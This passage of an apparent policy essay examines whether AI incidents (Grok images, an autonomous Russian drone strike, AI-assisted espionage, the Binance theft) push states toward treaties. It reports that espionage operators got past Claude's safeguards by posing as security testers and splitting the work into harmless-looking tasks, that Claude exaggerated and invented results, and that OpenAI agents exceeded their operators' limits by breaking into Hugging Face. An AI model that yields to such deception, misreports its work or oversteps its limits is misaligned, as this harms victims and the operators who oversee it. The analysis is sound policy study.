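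The AI case closest to the smelter is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access abroad. Its home state can order it to change the model or switch it off, so that state can reasonably have a duty of diligence. The match is weaker if the company trains a model in one state, runs it in a second and serves a user in a third who harms somebody in a fourth. More than one state could then have had a duty to act, and the articles contain no formula for dividing that duty. If the developer publishes the model's weights, its home state has real control only until release, so diligence can mean little more than checking the model beforehand.

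The articles also apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", words the Commission chose to exclude the effects of economic and social policy. Harm from an AI system that shut down a neighbour's power grid or helped somebody release a pathogen would have a fair chance of qualifying, but harm from a humiliating picture probably would not. A conversation that deepened a teenager's despair would also raise the question of whether it caused the harm that followed, which the American settlements left open. Sulphur dioxide caused damage in Washington State without anyone there taking part, whereas every Grok image began with a person's request.

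States have a broader duty not to let their territory be used to harm other states. This duty might cover digital harm, but governments disagree on whether it is binding in that area. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations included a version of it for information technology in a list of voluntary norms. Different rules govern attacks that a state itself directs. In the Grok affair, governments aimed their blocks, orders and inquiries at X and xAI, and did not base their response on a claim that the United States had failed in a duty to control the companies.

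### How repeated harm can still lead to common rules

The numerical example leaves out competition. Around 1900, white phosphorus was destroying the jaws of workers in match factories. Each country could have protected its own workers by banning the substance, but manufacturers warned that foreign rivals would undersell them. In 1906 several European states agreed in Bern to ban the manufacture, import and sale of such matches. The harm was domestic, but trade gave governments a reason to want a treaty. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 is a larger example of a treaty on mostly domestic harm, since most smokers fall ill in the country where they bought their cigarettes. Both treaties came after decades of accumulating harm, and neither was the result of a single incident.

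The European Union has produced the fastest common rule on AI-made sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers putting such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, according to the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also affects general-purpose tools, because providers need adequate safeguards against such output before they can sell in the EU (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

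The Grok scandal was probably a major reason for the ban. The Commission had proposed its package of changes to the AI Act in November 2025, before the scandal, and legislators added the ban afterwards. So an incident of repeated harm helped produce binding law for 27 countries within a year. This was possible because those countries already had a common legislature and did not have to negotiate a new agreement, and because the United States had no veto.

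EU law can also change products elsewhere when a company finds it cheaper to build one version for the whole world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It is likely to be weak here, since xAI has already promised different features for one country, the Philippines. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition while it was failing to enforce the rules it had.

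The Lowy Institute's article argues for common principles in Southeast Asia through ASEAN, the regional association, because separate bans leave companies with a patchwork of rules and people poorly protected where the rules are weak. That is a good argument for harmonisation, but governments don't face the kind of pressure that match exporters applied in 1906. A market-access rule like the EU's binds foreign and domestic sellers alike, so a country that adopts one doesn't put its own companies at a disadvantage to less careful rivals at home. They are at a disadvantage only when they sell abroad, and the United States and China have the most foreign chatbot sales to lose.

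## A drone that chose its own target in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that nobody was steering the drone and that an AI system on board had selected its final target. Ukraine cannot block a Russian weapon the way Indonesia could block Grok. Twelve weeks after the report, the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on weapons of this kind. Incidents seldom happen so close to a scheduled decision, so this one is a fair test of whether such deaths can change the position of governments that have long refused a binding agreement.

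### What the investigators found

The Times relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site Meduza, lists their evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane, and it flew in a group of about six. None of them was transmitting radio signals. They carried video cameras but had no antennas, so an operator could not see the video or send commands.

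Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that killed the three civilians had no encryption. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read its object-recognition code. The experts said the code showed which kinds of target the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack.

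The investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, as it approached, its onboard AI picked out propane tanks as the target. The drone never reached the tanks. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. People were sheltering close by.

Both armies had already used machine vision on a large scale, but only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator had chosen. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Semafor, 2026) reports that experts believe the civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. They were probably not the first such deaths in the war. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a test near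 Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets.

All the forensic evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officials showed the Times's reporters two other drones from the attack, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antennas show only that nobody was steering, since a drone without an antenna could fly to fixed coordinates without selecting a target. The claim that software chose the target therefore depends on the recognition code, which Ukrainian experts have described.

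Even if the experts are right about the code, it is less clear that AI caused the deaths. A sceptical official would ask whether the three civilians would have lived if the drone had carried no AI. Russia was sending drones at the city in waves, and a human-piloted drone could have hit the same petrol station. People also decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The software selected propane tanks as its target, not the three civilians, who died because the drone could not get past a building.

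### Who took the blame

Blame could fall on the AI system, the operators, the Russian state or the makers of the parts. Headlines tended to focus on the drone itself. Semafor also drew attention to the minicomputer, which Nvidia does not sell in Russia but buyers there can get through resale markets. The outlet treated the minicomputer as a sign of how hard it is to keep technology from American adversaries.

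Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer, thinks international criminal law is hard to apply to the operators, because it requires intent tied to a particular attack and they "selected a target category, not a victim". A commander who launches a system that kills unforeseeably and out of anyone's sight is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He also sets out the opposing view, that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for what it does. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes a similar position in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). She says the commander stays accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

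This argument is about individuals, but a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever a particular soldier intended. Russia's responsibility for the attack therefore does not depend on how the targeting software worked. A foreign ministry sees the Zaporizhzhia attack mainly as a Russian strike on a Ukrainian city and only secondarily as an AI incident.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases where people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island, where official accounts stressed operator error over the misleading instruments, and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the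 Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

Experiments partly support her. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to divide the blame for a pedestrian's death between two drivers who shared control of a car. When only one driver had erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both erred, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that the public might underreact to faulty AI in cars.

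Studies of weapons give a more mixed picture. For *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. About 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51 percent were comfortable making them about the drone. Among participants who were comfortable making such judgments, more than 80 percent said that the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three was deciding. But they distributed blame differently, and were less ready to excuse a machine than a human pilot as part of a chain of command.

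In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved, which is the reverse of Elish's pattern. The most likely explanation is that the driver in the car study could reach the wheel and prevent the death, whereas a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is far away when it strikes. The Russian operators are much more like that commander than like the driver.

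Blame also affects how angry people get, and anger is part of what pushes governments to act. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring and found that people were less outraged, and less likely to hold the company responsible, when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. If the same is true of killing, an attack that the public attributes to software might produce less pressure for a treaty than an identical attack by a pilot. The finding may well not apply, because hiring is very different from war. All these experiments also used invented cases, and none included participants whose own country was under attack by the machine's owner.

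The evidence from Zaporizhzhia took seven weeks to reach the public, but people sometimes blame AI before there is any evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using AI tools to help plan strikes, and commentators soon suggested that one of these tools had picked the school. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence, which still listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. Software may have passed on the old entry, or helped planners move too fast to check it, but armies made such mistakes long before they had AI.

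People disagreed over whether to call OpenAI's agents "rogue" after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The word is accurate if it means only that the agents went beyond the limits their operators had set. But if it suggests a rebellion, it misleads by drawing attention away from the company that built and ran them. "Loss of control" describes such an event without implying a motive.

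The choice of words could affect diplomacy too. If everyone treats an incident as a machine failure, it comes closer to being no one's fault. That might help diplomacy after a laboratory accident, but it had little chance of helping here, because Russia had aimed the drone at a city.

### How the consensus rule works

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty. Its parties last adopted a protocol banning a new kind of weapon, the blinding laser, in 1995. They decide by consensus, so each of the 128 has a veto, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

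The rule also covers procedure. On 16 November, the first day of the review conference, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week (Stanciuc 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, citing Politico). The other delegations met informally to get around the veto. A country that wants no treaty can use up much of a five-day conference before anyone discusses the treaty.

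The previous review conference, in 2021, had also failed to agree after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK. In 2023 the parties settled for a weaker task, telling a group of government experts to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

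The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, eleven days after the Times published its story, so the group's last session was governments' first chance to change their positions in response. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey used the session to repeat that the group's work should neither lead to a legally binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the report as heavily watered down and says the two countries gradually weakened the text.

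### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty came to the November conference with a clear majority. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. They wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. The ICRC, the UN secretary-general and the Pope all wanted binding rules. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news site Jurist.

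Løvold, who followed the talks from Geneva, describes how the text shrank.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Treaty talks with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | No settled commitment to treaty talks |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly a restatement of existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
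| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Some legal force, extent unknown |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Talks on limits, legal force undecided |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | More drafting, legal force and content both undecided |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2 a.m. version, and both were removed. Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

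The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties will decide that, again by consensus, only after the drafting is finished. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one because the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements, but it falls short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

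### The arguments on each side

Most governments at the conference held that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Those laws require an attacker to verify that a target is military and to take precautions to spare civilians. It is hard to see how a commander could verify a target that a machine will pick later, where nobody is watching. Hinds also objects on moral grounds that an algorithm should not determine who lives and dies, however accurate or advanced the weapon becomes. Some supporters also fear that the weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, points out that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build them, unlike nuclear weapons.

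Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms, with each country imposing its own controls in line with existing law, and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It also had strategic reasons for this position. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the United States vowed in its 2025 national security strategy to dominate autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

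Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, says that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but saw the Americans as looking for a text that everyone could accept. American delegates also mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. But the United States also opposed a binding treaty, so removing Russia's veto would not have been enough to get one.

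Supporters of a treaty can cite Zaporizhzhia as a case in which a weapon selected a target where no human could check for civilians. Opponents can reply that attacking a petrol station in a city without proper precautions is already illegal, so the problem is that Russia breaks the law, and it would break a new treaty too. That reply is reasonable for Russia but weaker for the many armies that try to follow the rules, because they would benefit from knowing what the duty to verify a target requires when software makes the final selection. A clear rule would also limit what manufacturers could sell to them.

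### Whether the deaths moved any government

No government that had opposed a treaty is known to have changed its position because of the strike. Russia, the United States, Israel and Turkey opposed binding rules both before and after it. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers.

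France and Germany moved the other way. Both had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate, but at the conference, according to Politico, France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The Guardian lists both among the countries that resisted a new law. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted a treaty most, softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

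The strike may have helped to persuade some undecided countries. The best evidence for this is the growth in support from just over 70 states in August to 98 in November, but that growth does not prove the strike had an effect. The August figure counts states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, while the November figure includes those merely open to a binding instrument. A deadline also makes governments declare positions they already held.

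China, Iran and Ukraine all said they were willing to accept a new protocol. China had already endorsed a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons in 2018, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would be covered. Ukraine had just lost three civilians to an autonomous weapon, but its willingness to accept rules did not stop its own forces from testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea.

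The war itself explains much of this. Both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that needs no link can still get through. News that a Russian drone with no antenna had crossed a defended city therefore alarmed humanitarian lawyers, but it also showed generals a weapon they could use. Fallout from Chernobyl gave no army an advantage, so governments could agree on rules about it without giving up anything they wanted to use. War has also led countries to withdraw from older weapons treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and Ukraine moved to suspend its participation, because they all put defence against Russia ahead of the ban.

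Three deaths are also very few compared with the war's other losses, and drones under human control were killing many more civilians. The United Nations attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. Russia, which had carried out the strike, also held a veto. It could reject wording without much further damage to its reputation, because it was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion and delegates did the final drafting behind closed doors.

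Governments that want a treaty can negotiate it elsewhere when their usual forum fails to agree. In August 2006, in the last days of its war with Hezbollah, Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, and unexploded bomblets went on killing and maiming civilians after the ceasefire. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on negotiating a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo instead, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel did not join.

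Lebanon was not the only cause of the cluster munitions treaty, since campaigners had been working on the issue for years, but the many recent victims there strengthened their case just as the consensus talks broke down. Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating AI weapons will also have to negotiate a treaty outside consensus talks. Such a treaty could start with close to 100 supporters and might in time make the weapons harder to sell and more shameful to use. It would place no new legal duty on the army that attacked Zaporizhzhia unless Russia joined.

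## AI-assisted attacks traced to a rival state

Few people doubted that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was Russian, but a cyberattack leaves no wreckage. The accused government can deny it, and outsiders often cannot tell who is right. In two recent cases involving AI systems, a rival of the United States was accused. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for espionage. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea. No government is known to have proposed an AI treaty in response to either case.

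### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, closing accounts and notifying victims and authorities. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

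The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its output.

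Anthropic had good evidence of how much work the AI did, because it could see requests arriving on its own servers at several per second, faster than any person could type. It gave readers far less evidence that China was responsible. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and called it well resourced and professionally coordinated, but it did not explain how it had connected the group to a state or publish technical traces that other security firms could compare with earlier campaigns. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for withholding this information, such as to avoid teaching the group how to evade detection. Chinese officials rejected the accusation, as they usually do in such cases.

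AI probably made the spying cheaper and faster, but Western governments had accused Chinese groups of similar intrusions for two decades before any model could help. A sceptical official could therefore doubt that AI caused the harm. The harm was also hard to see, since Anthropic did not name the victims and the intruders only copied data.

A US House committee asked Anthropic to testify. No government is known to have publicly confirmed the attribution or imposed sanctions because of it. The US even eased its limits on chip exports to China for a time. Less than four weeks after Anthropic published its findings, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are useful for training AI, to approved customers in China.

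### The Binance theft

Two days after the theft of 29 October, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It tied the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking campaign that it also blames for a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The FBI published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen funds.

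Outsiders could check where the money went, because cryptocurrency transactions appear on public ledgers, but there is less public evidence about who broke in. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tracing firm Elliptic followed the money through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions. But a ledger doesn't show who controls a wallet. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, so people tracing the money may be watching the launderers rather than the hackers. The attackers had also destroyed many of their traces inside Binance.

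Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*, 2026) and a grave violation of her country's sovereignty (Xinhua, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist*, 2026).

AI mattered less in the Binance hack than in the espionage campaign. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists one of Binance's internal AI tools among several means the hackers used, but they relied mostly on old-fashioned deception. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the operation began in June and that the hackers got into two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. Elliptic's co-founder thought the laundering was automated under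 human supervision and probably not run by an AI agent.

The United States responded with existing tools. By 23 November it had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion and had filed for the forfeiture of $1.1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The State Department urged all UN members to enforce existing sanctions on North Korea. South Korea was more cautious, and a week after the theft an official in Seoul said the government had not begun discussing sanctions because the facts were not fully established, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). The foreign ministry said it was reviewing possible measures.

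There was little public pressure for anything more ambitious. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reports that Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full. North Korea has been under binding Security Council sanctions since 2006, but they are difficult to enforce. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored violations.

### When a state is responsible for private hackers

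Under international law, a state is responsible for an act only if the act counts as the state's own and breaks one of its obligations. The International Law Commission set out these rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Acts by soldiers and officials in their official capacity count as the state's own, even if they exceed their orders. Acts by private people usually count only if they follow the state's instructions or work under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own.

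The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it holds a state responsible for an armed group's acts. The United States financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, but in 1986 the Court did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. In 1999 an appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal used a looser test for organised armed groups, which required only that a state have "overall control" of the group. The Court refused to apply that test in 2007, when it ruled that the genocide at Srebrenica was not Serbia's own act. It still found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide.

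Anthropic's description of the espionage group as "state-sponsored" doesn't settle whether the hacking was legally China's own act. It would be if the hackers belonged to a Chinese military unit or were contractors whom a ministry had paid to break into particular targets. It probably would not be if they were criminals who stole the data first and looked for a government buyer later. China could then be at fault only under the disputed duty to stop them. The question is easier for North Korea, because American officials describe TraderTraitor as part of the government's own campaign.

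Proving which state carried out an attack may not prove that it broke international law. No general treaty prohibits peacetime espionage, and governments disagree on whether a remote intrusion by itself violates another country's sovereignty. A state harmed by a violation of international law may take countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but if it has accused the wrong state, its countermeasures are themselves illegal.

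Governments usually accuse other states of such attacks as a political act, with no court to test the evidence. A state can therefore face sanctions on evidence that would not satisfy a judge, or dismiss good evidence because no court has ruled on it. Under voluntary norms that UN experts, including Americans and Chinese, drew up in 2015, states should substantiate their accusations. After Chernobyl, governments avoided this kind of dispute because they had radiation readings.

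### How blame works against a treaty

Unlike a treaty, sanctions don't need the accused state's agreement. An accuser can freeze funds, charge individuals or restrict exports on its own authority, often within weeks, and without accepting limits on its own conduct. On 28 October, the day before the Binance theft, Washington had already sanctioned ten people and one entity over a different North Korean scheme, in which IT workers defraud American companies, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. Such measures had not ended North Korean cybercrime, but officials knew how to use them. Export controls also appeal to the accuser because they slow a competitor, even if they do nothing to prevent the next attack.

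A state that signs a new rule right after being accused of an attack can look as if it is confessing. The state that accused it can also seem to be rewarding the attack by offering an agreement, particularly if the deal includes lifting sanctions or selling chips. In the United States, a formal treaty would also need the Senate's consent, and senators could reasonably doubt that a state that denies an attack would later admit to violating the treaty.

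The accuser may not want a ban on using AI for espionage either. The United States also spies through computer networks, so the ban would bind its own agencies. It would prefer a rule against China's practices that does not restrict its own, which China has no reason to accept. The two countries could agree more easily on a ban on attacking hospitals or power grids in peacetime, but such a ban would not have covered the campaign Anthropic discovered.

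### WannaCry

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry, which locked files and demanded payment, hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount. It encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service, and the attack cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address that the program was checking.

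Security researchers linked the attack to North Korea within days. The United States formally blamed North Korea that December, with support from Britain, Japan and other allies, and North Korea denied involvement. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018, and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2020. These measures targeted individuals and organisations, and no treaty on state conduct followed. The UN adopted a convention on cybercrime in 2024, but it came out of a Russian initiative and deals mainly with crimes by individuals.

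Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with clarifying that critical services such as health care are off limits. That is a modest gain, since the voluntary UN norms of 2015 already included a norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Governments reaffirmed it in 2021 and named medical facilities as an example, but by then the pandemic had given them a more recent reason.

Blame only partly explains why no treaty followed the attack. Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on the lack of any international body with jurisdiction over it or a procedure ready for it. The timing also counts against blame as the main cause. A UN expert group on state conduct in cyberspace failed to agree on a report in June 2017, a month after the attack and six months before Washington's formal accusation. Its members disagreed about how the law of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyberattacks,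 and North Korea wasn't a member.

Some of the blame for WannaCry also fell on the United States, because the program exploited a flaw in Windows using code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft criticised governments for stockpiling such flaws, and had already called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to restrain them. A treaty on disclosing software flaws would have placed duties on the United States as well as North Korea. The US government instead published its internal rules for deciding which flaws to disclose, which kept those decisions under its own control.

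### The origin of COVID-19

The virus that causes COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, China, in 2019. Official counts exceed seven million deaths, and estimates of all excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million. Governments still disagree on whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group found that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had requested.

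The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 hurt cooperation early. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China put heavy duties on Australian barley, officially for unrelated trade reasons. Wilkinson and colleagues list contested origins, politicised experts and blame on particular actors among the features that make a crisis least likely to lead to good governance.

Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement, and in May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the binding Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. China voted for it, although much of the world still held it responsible for the pandemic. The United States, which had accused China, took no part in the vote. Trump's January 2025 order to withdraw from the WHO had cited the organisation's handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China" and ended American participation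 in the negotiations.

The countries that remained argued hardest over what poorer countries would receive, such as vaccines, for sharing samples of dangerous viruses, and blame was not the main source of delay. They left the question of what poorer countries would receive to an annex, which they had to adopt before the agreement could open for signature. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Wilkinson and colleagues consider it weak, partly because its commitments on vaccines and funding are vague or non-binding. The origin dispute helps explain why the United States is not part of the agreement, but it explains much less about why the text is weak.

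### When an accused state agrees

Blame can also make an agreement more attractive to the accused government. It may lose trade, investment or a summit it wants, and the simplest way to reassure others is to make a promise about its future conduct. If the promise is reciprocal, the accused doesn't have to admit anything, as with the treaties after Chernobyl. China concealed the 2003 SARS outbreak, yet two years later it joined other governments in tightening the binding rules on reporting disease.

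The closest precedent for AI is a 2015 agreement between China and the United States on commercial hacking. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets. China denied the charges and walked out of a bilateral working group on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi Jinping was due to visit, the United States prepared sanctions. That September, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Xi admitted no wrongdoing, and the United States gave up little, since it maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies. Both countries could still spy for political and military purposes.

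This was a political commitment, and its effect is uncertain. The security company FireEye later found fewer intrusions by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

Syria went further and accepted binding obligations. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, and the Security Council ordered the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons in a resolution that did not name the attacker. But Syria was under threat of American air strikes, and the treaty it joined already existed. International inspectors later concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017.

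In both cases the accuser made a specific threat and was willing to drop it in return for a promise. China could fit this pattern after an AI incident, because it wants advanced chips and steady trade. North Korea fits badly, because it is already under heavy sanctions and earns money from the thefts it would have to give up. After an AI-assisted espionage campaign, Washington and Beijing might each agree to investigate the other's reports of hackers on its own territory using AI against hospitals or power grids. Neither would have to admit to spying or stop it. Such an agreement would be useful, but far narrower than limits on frontier models.

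### What a no-fault AI incident could look like

AI is unlikely to produce many no-fault incidents. Nearly all frontier models come from companies in the United States or China, so investigators could usually connect a failure to one of the two rivals. Misuse can involve both countries, as when Chinese operators, by Anthropic's account, used an American model. Washington could blame the operators, and Beijing could reply that an American company built and sold the tool.

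A few kinds of incident could spread the blame or leave it with nobody. These examples are hypothetical.

| Incident | Why neither rival carries the blame | What could bring blame back |
|---|---|---|
| Models in both countries fail because of a flaw in software that both sets of developers use | Both relied on the same faulty code | Evidence that an intelligence agency planted the flaw |
| Criminals in a third country combine an American model with a Chinese one to attack hospitals | Both countries supplied part of the means | A quarrel over which model did more |
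| An American and a Chinese laboratory each lose control of a model within a few weeks | Each has had the same accident | One government hides its case |

The paired laboratory accidents would probably do the most to encourage an agreement on frontier models, because each government would have seen the danger at home and could not dismiss it as another country's failing. But they would have this effect only if both became known. A government that learned of its own accident first would be tempted to keep quiet and criticise the other government.

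Past failures of shared software suggest that the absence of blame isn't enough to make states cooperate, because governments still compete to learn of weaknesses first. In 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used by businesses and governments around the world. Nobody had planted the flaw, and the engineer reported it to the volunteers who maintained the code. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division because it hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

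Accidents may also harm some states more than others. A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike's software. The more the United States and China separate their chips, models and cloud services, the fewer accidents will affect both countries.

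Governments can influence how much blame follows an accident by deciding beforehand how to investigate it. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, air accidents are investigated only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. A similar arrangement for AI would let American and Chinese specialists examine a failure together without first agreeing on who was at fault. It would help little after a deliberate attack, and each country would still have to show the other's specialists something of how its models work.

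## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

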